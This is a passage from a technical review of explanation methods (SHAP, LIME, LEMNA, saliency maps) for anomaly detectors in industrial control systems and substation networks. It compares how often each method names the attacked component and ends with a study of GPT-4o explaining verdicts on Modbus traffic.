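### Explaining a detector with many outputs

SHAP, LIME and LEMNA are designed for models with a single output, such as the probability of an attack. But an autoencoder for a plant with 51 sensors and actuators has at least 51 outputs. Like earlier researchers, Fung and colleagues pick the input with the largest prediction error and explain only the detector's prediction for that input.

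This would work well in the tank example. The level sensor has the largest error, so SHAP explains why the detector predicted a high level and attributes most of that prediction to the flow meter's false readings. Ranking the errors would have identified only the level sensor. But an operator could easily misread the scores, because they explain the predicted level, not the real one. If the level sensor's readings were false, SHAP would still list the inputs behind an accurate prediction. The method also ignores every other input that the detector predicted badly, which could matter if an intruder had tampered with two unrelated parts of the plant.

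Another option is to explain the total error, a single number. Saliency maps do this. The choice doesn't arise for detectors whose final output is a single score, such as the autoencoder with a one-class support vector machine in *Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control System Cybersecurity* (2022).

### The Bristol system for water-plant data

*WaXAI* (Mathuros, Venugopalan and Adepu, 2024) combined two such detectors with four explanation methods and tested them on SWaT's process data. One detector, DeepSVDD, is a neural network that maps normal data close to a central point and scores new data by its distance from that point. The other, ECOD, estimates how rare each reading is compared with past readings and combines these estimates into a score.

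*Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that two detectors, ECOD and DeepSVDD, together flagged 40 of the 41 attacks. ECOD caught more attacks than DeepSVDD but raised more false alarms, and the researchers recommended running both. Whenever a detector flags an anomaly, the system runs SHAP, LIME and accumulated local effects. The last of these traces how the score changes on average as one input moves through its range. The system runs integrated gradients only on DeepSVDD, because ECOD has no neural network from which to compute gradients.

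An anomaly that both detectors flag could therefore come with seven sets of scores, and the operator would need a rule for choosing among them or combining them. The extra methods may add little for ECOD, because its score is largely a sum of one term per reading. Ranking those terms should give much the same result as SHAP with far less computation.

#### Several readings from one sensor

Detectors often read a window of consecutive values, which multiplies the number of inputs. In *Unveiling anomalies in industrial control systems* (2025), Oswal, Shinde and Murli apply Kernel SHAP to an autoencoder whose windows contain 12 readings from each of SWaT's 51 sensors and actuators, or 612 numbers. An operator wants one score per sensor, so systems usually add up the scores of each sensor's readings. Franco de la Peña and colleagues list the Bristol system as one that does this.

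Grouping each sensor's readings before applying SHAP, so that each sensor is one player, can give different results from scoring the readings separately and adding up their scores. Suppose the detector's score rises by 6 only if two readings from sensor A and one from sensor B are all abnormal. SHAP gives each reading 2, so adding up the scores gives 4 for A and 2 for B. With one player per sensor, each sensor gets 3. Adding up afterwards can thus favour a sensor just because it supplies more numbers. The same can happen with a valve if the data use a separate column for each of its positions.

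### Choosing what counts as normal

SHAP and integrated gradients explain how a window differs from normal data, so their scores depend on which normal data the designer chooses. An average is the simplest choice but may describe a state that never occurs. If a pump runs half the time, its average state is 0.5, even though the pump can only be on or off. Likewise, the average traffic over the ten-second polling cycle in the simulated Modbus network may not match the traffic in any single second.

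Fung and colleagues found that integrated gradients did worse than plain saliency maps in their tests. They suggest this is partly because neither a single reference input nor a sample of them can represent a plant's normal behaviour well.

A background sample of real windows avoids averages but can still produce impossible combinations. If SHAP takes an open valve from the alert and a flow of zero from a background window, the detector scores a plant state that couldn't exist. Its output for that state may be erratic, and SHAP uses that output to divide credit among the inputs.

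The background sample also determines what SHAP compares a window with. Franco de la Peña and colleagues draw their 500 background windows from normal operation and attacks in the same proportions as their training data, which they can do because their detector is a supervised classifier. Their scores therefore show how a window differs from this mixture, not from normal operation alone. For a plant that changes between day and night production, it would make sense to compare a night alert with normal nights. Otherwise, inputs that change every night could get the highest scores.

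### Inputs that move together

SHAP can split credit between correlated inputs. In a packet flood, for example, the packet count and byte count both rise. Suppose that either one alone raises the score by 4, and that both together also raise it by 4 because the second adds no new information. An unrelated login feature adds 3. SHAP then assigns 2 to the packet count, 2 to the byte count and 3 to the login feature, so the login feature ranks first even though the flood contributed more to the score. Treating the two flood features as a single input when computing SHAP values would give them the full 4 points.

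Credit can also shift to an input that the detector doesn't use. Suppose a detector reads the packet count and ignores the byte count. If software fills in missing inputs without regard to the known ones, the byte count gets no credit. This matches how the detector works but requires impossible combinations, such as a flood of packets with hardly any bytes. If software fills in only values that fit the known ones, the combinations are realistic. But a high byte count then implies a high packet count, so SHAP gives half the credit to the byte count, which had no effect on the detector. Franco de la Peña and colleagues describe both approaches, and the choice depends on whether the explanation should be about the detector or the plant.

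In a plant, physical connections cause much of the correlation. *ASTRO* (2026) shows SHAP scores for an attack on level sensors in a water plant. Those sensors and the pumps directly connected to them got most of the credit, which the paper presents as correct localisation. The scores do narrow the search to one part of the plant, but an operator would not be able to tell from them alone whether the sensors or the pumps were under attack.

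### Computing time

An exact Shapley calculation tests every combination of inputs. Grouping the inputs by SWaT's six process stages gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and testing each against 500 background windows takes 32,000 runs of the detector. If the 44 sensors and actuators that Franco de la Peña and colleagues kept are treated separately, there are about 17.6 trillion combinations, so software tests only a sample and the scores are approximate. LIME and LEMNA also use randomly altered copies of the input, so two explanations of the same alert may differ slightly.

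According to the instructions for Fung and colleagues' software, explaining one attack takes an estimated 20 minutes to two hours, depending on the computer. This includes applying saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA to 150 time steps from each of two starting points, so each step takes about 4 to 24 seconds. At the slower speed, explaining the substation testbed's 97 false alerts a day would take about 39 minutes of computing, which is manageable. Explaining the 7,400 false alerts that the flood detector could raise in an hour would take more than eight hours, even at the faster speed.

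### From a traffic feature to a device

Fung and colleagues note that scores for sensors and actuators can serve directly as suggestions of where to look, whereas detectors for network data often use constructed features that somebody has to interpret. For example, the most influential feature overall in *Explainable Threat Attribution for IoT Networks Using Conditional SHAP* (2026) was the time between packets, which helps distinguish kinds of attack but doesn't belong to any device.

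How easily an analyst can trace a high score to a machine depends heavily on what the feature summarises. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies SHAP to a single flow, and the flow's duration and bytes per second get the highest scores. Neither feature identifies a machine, but a flow connects two addresses, which the analyst can look up in the flow record. A feature such as "mean packet length in the window" may cover every device on the network, and then someone has to trace it back to the packets.

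#### Tracing a mean packet length

One way to do this is to remove each connection's packets in turn and recalculate the feature. Suppose that the mean packet length is normally 120 bytes and rises to 149 in the window that raised the alert. The stored packets might look like this:

| Connection | Packets | Mean length (bytes) | Window mean without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller–relay A | 400 | 100 | 178 |
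| Controller–relay B | 400 | 100 | 178 |
| Controller–workstation | 200 | 200 | 136 |
| Laptop–relay B | 50 | 720 | 120 |

The mean returns to 120 only when the laptop's packets are removed, so the operator should look at the laptop and relay B. If several features had high scores, software could remove a connection's packets, recalculate all the features and run the detector again. It could also compute Shapley values with each connection as a player. Four connections give only 16 combinations, but the software would have to rebuild the features from packets for each one.

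Tracing only works if the plant stores the packets, or at least separate totals for each connection. It also works poorly for missing traffic. If the workstation went silent and the laptop were absent, the mean would fall to 100 bytes, and removing either remaining connection would not change it. Software would need a record of the usual connections to detect a missing one. Features that depend on the order of packets, such as variation in the gaps between them, are even harder to trace, because removing one connection changes the gaps between the remaining packets.

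*Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT* (2026), a paper on medical devices, averages each feature over the window before running Kernel SHAP. This greatly reduces the computation, but a short burst and a steady small increase can have the same average, so the explanation can't show when in the window the trouble occurred.

#### Keeping the sender's name beside the data

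A designer can make alerts easier to trace by splitting the traffic before computing features. *Explainable Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection in IEC 61850 GOOSE Networks* does this for GOOSE, the protocol that substation devices use to announce status changes and trip commands. The software groups packets by message identifier and the sender's hardware address, then computes features for each group over windows of 0.1 to 3 seconds. It discards the identifiers before training, but it could keep them in a separate column excluded from the model's input, so that each alert would identify a sender.

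The study uses error ranking to explain its alerts. GOOSE messages carry a state number, which rises when something changes, and a sequence number, which rises with each repetition. When attackers suppressed or falsified messages, most of the error came from unusual jumps in these numbers. In flooding attacks, the packet count and other traffic features contributed more, especially in longer windows. A protection engineer could understand either result, though the study charts them by attack type, not by device.

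It also matters which part of the detector raised the alarm. One autoencoder checks the numbering and another checks timing and volume. With one-second windows, each flagged 7 of the 11 windows with falsified messages. The timing model also flagged 618 normal windows, while the numbering model flagged no normal ones. An operator who knew which model raised an alert would have good reason to look at the numbering alerts first.

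GOOSE doesn't authenticate senders, though, so a forged address would mislead this method too.

#### Highlighting part of the recording

Some methods mark part of the recorded traffic itself rather than scoring summary features. *A Method for Explainable Anomaly Detection in Substation Networks Through Deep Learning* (Tavolato, Eigner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a substation's network logs with a deep-learning classifier and highlights the section of the trace that the classifier treated as a sign of an anomaly. *A method for smart grid intrusion detection through explainable deep learning* (Ciaramella, 2025) does something similar for IEC 60870-5-104, a protocol for controlling power equipment remotely. It compares ten neural networks, most designed for image recognition, and the best one classified recordings with 90% accuracy. Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM then produce heat maps of the regions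 that influenced the result. Both need access to the neural network's internal layers.

An analyst can read addresses directly from the packet headers in a highlighted section, without working backwards from an average. But packets from many devices are interleaved in a busy network, so even a short section may contain traffic from most of them. The analyst would still have to decide which packets mattered.

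Ciaramella also checked the robustness of the two heat maps by measuring how similar they were. Agreement between them is reassuring, but the methods that produced them are closely related and could make the same mistake. A stronger test would be to remove the highlighted packets and see whether the classifier still detects an attack.

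## How often attributions name the right component

Two heat maps can agree and both be wrong, so testing them requires attacks whose targets are known. The water testbeds provide these because the staff who carried out the attacks recorded which sensor or actuator they manipulated. Early tests were encouraging but small. Kravchik and Shabtai ranked SWaT's inputs by prediction error and found the target in eight of the ten attacks they checked, looking at between one and four of the top inputs each time. They left the dataset's other attacks unchecked. Hwang and Lee tested SHAP on only two attacks. At the NDSS security conference in early 2024, Fung and colleagues presented a much larger test, with considerably worse results.

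### 156 manipulations in three plants

The test covered 156 manipulations, each a change to one sensor or actuator. Of these, 43 came from SWaT and 24 from WADI, a water distribution testbed. When an attack changed several components at once, the team counted each change separately. The other 89 came from a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. In the simulation, the team manipulated one component at a time by two to five standard deviations.

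Three of the five detectors were neural networks that predicted the plant's next state from the previous 50 readings of every component. One was a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns over time, and two were recurrent networks (GRU and LSTM), which carry information from one reading to the next. The other two detectors, AR and PASAD, are statistical methods that model each component separately.

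The team compared error ranking with eight attribution methods, including SHAP, LIME, LEMNA and integrated gradients. Saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA did best in a preliminary test on artificial inputs, so the main comparisons use those three.

To score the rankings, Fung and colleagues introduced a measure called AvgRank. It takes the manipulated component's place in the ranking, divides it by the number of components, and averages the result over all manipulations:

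AvgRank = average of (place of the manipulated component / number of components)

In a plant with 50 components, a method that ranks the manipulated valve 5th in one attack and 20th in another scores 5/50 = 0.10 and 20/50 = 0.40, so its AvgRank is 0.25. Lower is better, and a random order would give about 0.5.

### Results at the moment of the alarm

The team first ranked components by their prediction error at the moment the detector raised its first alarm. The table shows the results for two of the neural networks.

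| Detector | Manipulations detected | Right component ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 103 | 40 (39%) | 59 (57%) | 70 (68%) | 0.187 |
| LSTM | 113 | 27 (24%) | 62 (55%) | 75 (66%) | 0.171 |

Attributions for the CNN ranked 39% of the targets first, and no other detector did better. The GRU had the best AvgRank, at 0.141. The CNN's AvgRank was 0.187, which would put the target in about tenth place on average in a plant with 51 components, like SWaT. Since 39% of the targets came first, the others would average about 15th.

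These percentages exclude manipulations that the detectors missed. The CNN detected about a quarter of all 156 manipulations and also ranked the right component first, and the LSTM did so for about a sixth.

AR and PASAD did much worse, with AvgRanks above 0.3. Fung and colleagues suggest this is because the two methods analyze each component separately, so every component that reacts to an attack looks abnormal. Chance may also have contributed. The team set the alarm threshold for these two methods so that 0.5% of normal readings would exceed it. At one reading a second, a ten-minute attack would contain about three readings above the threshold even if the attack had no effect on the method's scores, and the test counted any alarm during an attack as a detection.

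At this stage, error ranking did better than the more elaborate methods with all three models. With the CNN, SHAP had an AvgRank of 0.224, LEMNA 0.246 and saliency maps 0.257. The order was the same with the LSTM, but with the GRU, saliency maps did better than LEMNA.

### The effect of timing

The neural networks take 50 readings as input, one per second. If a detector raises the alarm ten seconds into an attack, 40 of those readings come from before the attack, so an attribution method has few readings that show it. If the alarm comes minutes later, the rest of the plant has already responded. In one SWaT attack, the attackers set a chemical sensor to a false value, which shut down part of the plant. The sensor's own error was too small to trigger an alarm. The GRU reacted more than 100 seconds later, when many other components had also drifted from their expected values.

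The next table divides the CNN's results by how many readings had passed since the attack began.

| Alarm raised after | Manipulations | Error ranking | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 readings | 52 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| 50–99 readings | 10 | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| 100 or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |

Half of the alarms came early, and LEMNA did especially badly on them. Operators want early alarms, so there is a trade-off here between fast detection and accurate attribution. Fung and colleagues also say that late alarms make attribution less accurate. Their figures support this for saliency maps and SHAP, but error ranking and LEMNA did best on late alarms. The middle row contains only ten manipulations, so small differences there mean little.

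The team then moved the input window to start when the attack did. LEMNA's AvgRank improved from 0.246 to 0.112 with the CNN and from 0.236 to 0.107 with the LSTM. LEMNA became the most accurate of the four methods with all three neural networks, while error ranking hardly changed.

In a real plant, nobody knows when an attack started until they have investigated it. Staff could still get some of the benefit by running LEMNA on stored readings and trying several starting points. This would help an investigation more than it would help an operator who has just received an alert.

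#### Attacks that the detector missed

Attribution also worked on manipulations that had not raised an alarm, provided that the window started with the attack. LEMNA's AvgRank was about the same for manipulations the CNN had missed (0.106) as for those it had detected (0.112). Error ranking did much worse on the missed manipulations (0.334) than on the detected ones (0.164). This makes sense, because errors too small to raise an alarm are also too small to stand out in a ranking.

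LEMNA cannot replace an alarm the detector failed to raise, but it could be useful afterwards. For example, if an operator finds a tank overflowing with no alarm, an engineer could run LEMNA on the readings from the hour before.

### Pumps, valves and careful attackers

Accuracy also depended heavily on the kind of component. These are the AvgRanks for the CNN with the window starting at the attack, including manipulations it missed:

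| Method | Sensors | Actuators with a continuous range | Actuators with fixed states, such as on/off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error ranking | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| Saliency map | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.281 |
| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

All four methods had trouble with on/off actuators. Fung and colleagues think this is because the methods treat a state as a quantity. If 0 means off and 1 means on, LEMNA may test the detector with a pump at 0.9, a state that does not exist and that the detector was not trained on. But the gap between on/off actuators and the others may partly reflect the data. Smaller manipulations were harder to attribute with every method, and the simulated plant, which supplied 33 of the 60 manipulated actuators, had only fairly large ones.

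Attacks on several components at once were also harder to attribute. With the CNN, LEMNA's AvgRank was 0.070 for single-component attacks and 0.252 for multi-component attacks. But all 89 simulated manipulations targeted a single component, so the difference may partly reflect the plant rather than the type of attack.

An attacker can make attribution fail by changing a value slowly. In the simulated plant, the team compared sudden changes to a sensor with gradual ones that reached the same value, using the five cases that all three neural networks detected. The CNN took an average of 200 seconds to detect the sudden changes and 1,232 seconds to detect the gradual ones. LEMNA's AvgRank rose from 0.117 to 0.551, slightly worse than a random order. Error ranking's AvgRank rose less, from 0.075 to 0.147. Five cases are few, but the difference is large. Most attacks in the public datasets are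 sudden.

### Combining several methods

Since error ranking did better on sensors and at the moment of the alarm, and the other methods did better on continuous actuators and with a well-placed window, Fung and colleagues combined them. They scaled the scores from error ranking, saliency maps and LEMNA to make them comparable, then added them up:

sensor's score = error + saliency + LEMNA

actuator's score = error + *β* × saliency + *β* × LEMNA

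Setting *β* above 1 reduces the relative weight of error ranking where it is weakest. Suppose an intruder has tampered with a pump, and a nearby level sensor is only reacting. The pump's three scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and the sensor's are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2. With equal weights, the sensor ranks first because its total is 1.1 and the pump's is 0.8. If the second and third scores are multiplied by a *β* of 2.5, the pump's total rises to 0.1 + 0.75 + 1.0 = 1.85, which puts it ahead of the sensor's 1.55.

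The combination had a lower AvgRank than any single method at most points in time, including when the team measured time from the alarm instead of the start of the attack. It worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm, a delay most operators could easily accept. However, the team found the best *β* and delay using the same attacks it used to report the results. The best *β* also varied between about 1.5 and 3.25 across plants and timings, and a plant with no recorded attacks could not tune it.

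### Later tests on the same water plant

In 2025, Avdalović and colleagues used AvgRank and a similar LSTM detector to test their method for capturing the combined effects of pairs of inputs. They averaged each method's scores over the 50 readings after the alarm. On SWaT, SHAP had an AvgRank of 0.291, LEMNA 0.302 and their own method about 0.34. All three ranked the right component first only 6% to 7% of the time. Their method did better than SHAP on attacks that targeted several components (0.154 against 0.189), but the detector had caught only eight such attacks.

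On WADI, SHAP ranked the right component first 71% of the time in single-component attacks. The same method, used with the same type of detector, can therefore look nearly useless on one water testbed and quite good on another.

#### Comparing with similar normal conditions

Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, tried to avoid the impossible plant states that SHAP can create when it fills in missing inputs. To score a sensor, their method looks for normal windows in which all the other components behaved much as they did during the anomaly. It then replaces the sensor's readings with those from the three best matches and measures how far the anomaly score drops:

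score of sensor *j* = average of [f(window) − f(window with normal readings for *j*)]

If a pump is running during the anomaly, for example, the method compares the tank level with levels from other times when the pump was running. This works poorly if an attack has already disturbed so many components that no normal window is a good match.

The main measure was recall, the share of attacked components ranked in the top three or top ten, averaged over attacks. The table shows results on SWaT for one detector. The last row shows the expected result of ranking 51 components at random.

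| Method | Recall, top three | Recall, top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional attribution | 53.7% | 69.4% |
| ShaTS, which groups readings by sensor | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Kernel SHAP | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Random order | 5.9% | 19.6% |

Conditional attribution also beat ShaTS with four other detectors, so the improvement does not depend on one model. Kernel SHAP is a poor baseline because it did no better than chance. It divided the credit among 2,550 separate readings (50 from each of 51 components) and may have tested too few combinations of them.

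The results for individual attacks are less impressive than the average. The top three included every attacked component in 17 of 36 attacks, some of them in five, and none in the remaining 14. Even when an attacked component made the top three, its share of the attribution could be small. In one attack, the manipulated flow meter made the top three with only about a tenth of the total.

Shorter windows mostly worked better. Top-three recall was 59% with five readings per window and 29% with 500, which fits the earlier finding that accuracy depends on how much of the window the attack fills. Each explanation took about 22 seconds. The team also tried the method on data from a working blast furnace. Engineers judged that it identified the correct group of sensors for nearly all the anomalies they reviewed, but the paper gives no counts.

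#### A model of the plant's normal states

Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues (2026), in *From Graphs to Gradients*, built a model of how SWaT's components depend on one another. It assigns a low "energy" to normal combinations of readings and a high energy to abnormal ones. A sensor's basic score is how sharply the energy changes when its reading changes slightly. For an on/off actuator, the score is the difference between the energy with the actuator on and the energy with it off:

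score of actuator *i* = |E(on) − E(off)|

This method treats on and off as separate states, which avoids impossible values such as a pump at 0.9. But the score is the same whichever state the pump is in. If the energy is 1 with the pump on and 9 with it off, the pump scores 8, the difference, both when an intruder has switched it off and when it is running as it should. The method also has scores that reflect the full range of plant states and the interactions between components.

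The paper reports that the top-ranked component was nearly always correct once the model included enough of the plant's variables, while the accuracy of GNNExplainer, a method for explaining graph neural networks, was close to zero. It presents these results only as curves, and they are hard to reconcile because the accuracy of the top-ranked component rose as the team added variables, while a measure of the whole ranking fell.

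The comparison is also slightly uneven, because GNNExplainer explains a trained model's prediction, while the energy scores come from a separate model of the plant. The scores could help an engineer find the problem, but they would not explain why a particular detector raised an alert. Evangelatos and colleagues add that their graph does not show cause and effect, which someone has to work out from knowledge of the control logic and the order of events.

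#### Can these figures be compared?

Although all of these papers use SWaT data, their figures cannot be compared directly because they use different metrics. Suppose an attack changes two of 51 components, and a method ranks one of them 1st and the other 40th. Top-three recall is 50%, because one of the two changed components is in the top three. Precision, which Evangelatos and colleagues use, is 33%, because one of the top three components is correct. AvgRank is 0.40, not much better than chance, because the other changed component ranks 40th.

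The sets of attacks differ as well. Fung and colleagues pooled attacks from three plants, and most of their figures cover only the manipulations that a detector caught. Comparisons within one paper are safer, but the team that proposed the new method has usually also chosen the settings for the methods it is compared with.

None of the tests covers false alerts. Avdalović and colleagues removed them before measuring accuracy, which is reasonable because a false alert has no right component to find. In a control room, though, an attribution method would rank the inputs for those alerts too, and someone could end up inspecting a healthy pump as a result.

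### Three reasons for a wrong name

When an explanation names the wrong component, the fault may lie with the explanation method, with the detector, or with neither.

#### The explanation misreports the detector

The usual check for faithfulness is to replace the top-ranked inputs with neutral values and see whether the detector's output changes. VoTE-XAI, one of the methods compared in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025), goes further for detectors made of decision trees by giving a minimal explanation that is provably correct about the model.

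Even the usual faithfulness check can be unreliable. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, point out that LIME's altered copies can break the rules of network protocols, such as by having TCP flags in a flow that does not use TCP or a mean packet size above the maximum. They made a version of LIME whose copies obey such rules and compared it with the original on four public traffic datasets, using three types of classifier. The faithfulness score changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons, so an explanation that seemed to match the model under one version seemed to contradict it under the other. The check replaces inputs with their averages, which can also produce impossible traffic, so it is hard to know which result to trust.

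#### The detector learned an artefact of the data

A faithful explanation can show that the detector is relying on something irrelevant. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, developed Trustee, a tool that uses a trained model and its training data to build a decision tree that imitates the model. The tree has to match the model's decisions closely and still be small enough for a person to read, and these aims conflict. By applying Trustee to published network-security models, they showed how to find shortcuts, meaningless correlations, and failures on data unlike the training data.

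One example is the flood detector of Alemayehu and colleagues, whose tree relied on gaps between packets that were far too long for a flood. Another comes from *Attribution-Driven Explainable Intrusion Detection with Encoder-Based Large Language Models* (2026), which used integrated gradients to examine two language models trained to classify traffic. One model recognised harmless traffic mainly by its destination port, so it might well miss an attack that used the same port. The other relied on many weak signs, which the paper describes as more robust.

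In cases like these, the explanation already describes the detector correctly, so a better explanation method would not give the operator a better answer. The remedy is to retrain the detector on better data.

#### The named component is only reacting

A correct alert with a correct explanation can still mislead the operator, because an attack on a pump may show up in a tank's level. An operator who then sends someone to replace the level sensor loses time.

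The preliminary test by Fung and colleagues suggests that this kind of error and bad timing cause much of the inaccuracy. They changed a single input in a normal window by two standard deviations and made sure that nothing else contributed to the error. With the CNN on SWaT, saliency maps and SHAP then ranked the changed input about six times closer to the top than error ranking did, and LEMNA about four times closer. The methods could evidently trace a single change through the detector, but they did worse than error ranking during attacks, when the plant's reaction produced many changes and the alarm was badly timed.

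Checking for this error requires attack records or knowledge of the plant, and testing the detector alone is not enough. Operators may do best to treat the top-ranked components as the area where the trouble became visible, and then trace the process upstream.

### Criteria for a good explanation

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2020) proposed six criteria that researchers still use. The first two apply to explanations in general, and the other four are specific to security.

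| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | Removing the top-ranked inputs changes the model's output |
| Sparsity | Only a few inputs get high scores |
| Completeness | The method gives a usable explanation for every kind of input |
| Stability | Repeated runs give the same explanation |
| Robustness | An attacker cannot easily manipulate the explanation |
| Efficiency | The explanation arrives quickly enough for the analyst's work |

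An explanation could meet all six criteria and still name the wrong component, because the criteria concern the model and the method, not the plant. Descriptive accuracy tests faithfulness. AvgRank, which Fung and colleagues based partly on sparsity and completeness, adds a comparison with the real target.

Stability alone can be especially misleading. In six of the 12 comparisons by El-Mahmoud and colleagues, ordinary LIME named the same top features in every run. In the same six, the version that obeys protocol rules had an average overlap between runs of only 0.575, where 1 means identical. Ordinary LIME's perfect score may therefore reflect how it made its altered copies more than it reflects the traffic.

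### From process data to network traffic

Some of these findings probably apply to traffic detectors too. A 30-second traffic window that ends just after an attack begins also consists mostly of normal packets. Protocols and port numbers are categories, like valve positions, so a method that treats them as quantities may go wrong in the same way. Attacks also have side effects on traffic. In the substation testbed, the relays' alarms made an uninvolved controller look abnormal.

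The accuracy figures do not apply to features such as mean packet length. Someone has to trace such a feature to a device before checking it against the attack records, and the tracing can also fail.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues come closest to measuring localisation with LIME on network traffic. They altered flows to fool a neural network, adjusted them to obey protocol rules again, and checked whether the explanation identified the changed features. Ordinary LIME ranked a changed feature first in 6.4% of cases and in the top three in 20%. For the version of LIME that obeys protocol rules, the figures were 15.2% and 38.4%. Both versions' rates are low, and they concern features of general network traffic, not devices in a plant.

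Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2026), in *XION*, object that attribution methods usually treat traffic features as independent and take an important feature for a cause. Their own detector learns from harmless traffic how each feature depends on others. It then scores a feature by the gap between its observed and predicted values, divided by the usual size of that gap:

violation of feature *i* = |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| / σᵢ

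If the byte count is normally about 100 times the packet count, the detector would flag both counts in a window with 50 packets and 20,000 bytes. It would flag the byte count because 50 packets should contain about 5,000 bytes, and the packet count because 20,000 bytes should mean about 200 packets. An analyst could not tell from either count alone that packets have become unusually large, but can from the two together. The explanation doesn't identify which device sent them. On standard datasets, the detector caught at least as many attacks as a common alternative. The researchers compared its explanations with SHAP's and with known attack behaviour, and don't claim to identify causes.

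No published figure appears to exist for how often SHAP, LIME or a saliency map identifies the right device in industrial traffic. The nearest result comes from Koistinen and colleagues, whose graph model ranked devices by reconstruction error and identified a correct controller in 15 of 22 alarms under generous scoring.

A model trained specifically to find the source can do much better. The timing method of Cibin and colleagues located the intruder in a ring of substation devices with about 95% accuracy on test data, and its F1 score stayed above 90% in rings of up to 12 devices. A model that predicts traffic volume instead reached an F1 score of only 39%, because the attack leaves the volume unchanged. Explaining that model's output with SHAP would probably not have located the intruder either, since its inputs contained almost no information about the intruder's location.

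## Turning an explanation into words and into a response

An operator who receives a correct ranking of sensors or traffic features still has to work out what it means and what to do about it. Several research teams now use language models to put such findings into sentences. Others turn the findings into firewall rules or let software respond by itself.

### A written record for each Modbus message

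In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, could judge Modbus traffic and explain its verdicts. Software first reduces each message to six short labels, or tokens, for its direction, function code, unit number, payload length, time since the previous message, and any error code. The length and time labels give only broad ranges, so a 14-byte payload becomes "LEN:B2" and an 87-millisecond gap becomes "IAT:B4".

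In a first pass, the model receives the tokens with a prompt that explains them, shows a few examples and sets out general principles, such as that reading from a device is usually normal but writing to one without a clear reason is suspicious. The model returns the label "normal" or "critical", along with a confidence value and a one-sentence reason.

In a second pass, the same model receives the tokens and the verdict, which it can no longer change. It copies the tokens that support the verdict, tags the kind of risk, and proposes a "what-if" change, which is one replacement token that should reverse the verdict. For a critical message with function code 129, which marks an error reply, the model might copy "FC:129" and suggest replacing it with function code 3, an ordinary read.

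The tokens leave out IP addresses, register numbers and the values written, so the record doesn't show an operator which computer sent a message. The model would also have missed the intruder in the bottling plant, because a command to write 65 to a register has the same tokens as a command to write 40.

#### Detection compared with ordinary classifiers

The team used two public Modbus datasets, CIC and LeMay. The ordinary classifiers learned from labelled training data, while GPT-4o had only its prompt.

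| Method | CIC: accuracy | CIC: critical messages detected | LeMay: accuracy | LeMay: critical messages detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.4% | 96.3% | 98.2% | 100% |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 97.6% | 88.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 96.7% | 86.1% | 99.7% | 100% |
| DistilBERT (small language model) | 97.4% | 87.9% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

On the LeMay dataset, GPT-4o and LightGBM differed only slightly in accuracy but widely in false alarms. The published figures imply that GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 4% of normal messages and LightGBM about 0.15%.

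GPT-4o's lead on CIC is hard to trust because the reported results are inconsistent. The share of critical messages in the test set can be calculated from a method's accuracy, recall and F1. It comes to about 41% from GPT-4o's scores and about 20% from LightGBM's, although the paper states that all methods used the same test set. The paper also describes GPT-4o's errors as mostly false alarms, but its figures imply that nearly all were missed attacks.

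Cost is another obstacle. A verdict with its explanation took a median of 0.91 seconds, and a thousand of them cost between $0.42 and $1.42. A network with 100 messages a second would need 8.64 million verdicts a day, costing roughly $3,600 to $12,300. The tokens are so coarse that, with one unit, ten function codes and no errors, there are only 2 × 10 × 4 × 5 = 400 possible messages, and the team set the model to give the same answer to the same input. A plant could therefore avoid most of the cost by storing the answers, but detection would then amount to looking up each message in a table of 400 verdicts.

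#### Testing the copied evidence

Every record quoted its tokens correctly. This rules out invented evidence but doesn't show that the verdict depended on the quoted tokens, so the team changed the messages and ran the first pass again.

| Change to the message | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only the quoted tokens | 95.6% kept their verdict with no loss of confidence |
| Remove the quoted tokens | 73.2% of verdicts reversed |
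| Make the "what-if" change | 23.4% of verdicts reversed |

Removing the quoted tokens reversed 95% of critical verdicts but only 44% of normal ones. This difference is plausible because a message usually counts as normal when nothing in it is suspicious, so no particular token is responsible. For critical messages, the quoted tokens are good evidence of what the model relied on, although the test is imperfect because a message without its function code is as unrealistic as a pump state of 0.9.

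The "what-if" changes are much less reliable. A statement that a message would have been normal with a different function code would usually be false. One likely reason is that many critical messages contain two suspicious tokens, so replacing one leaves the other. Kong and colleagues treat these changes as a diagnostic and present the records as material for an audit, not as full explanations for people. None of the three tests covers the one-sentence reason from the first pass, which an operator would probably read first.

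### Sentences built from learned rules

GPT-4o had general information about Modbus but none about the plant. In *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis*, Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026) supply that information with a digital twin, a software model of a particular plant. Their twin learns from process data, grouping past windows of each sensor's readings by the state of the actuators, because a rising tank level may be normal when the inlet valve is open but alarming when it is closed. For each group, it records the normal range of 13 statistics, including the minimum, the maximum and the slope in each third of the window.

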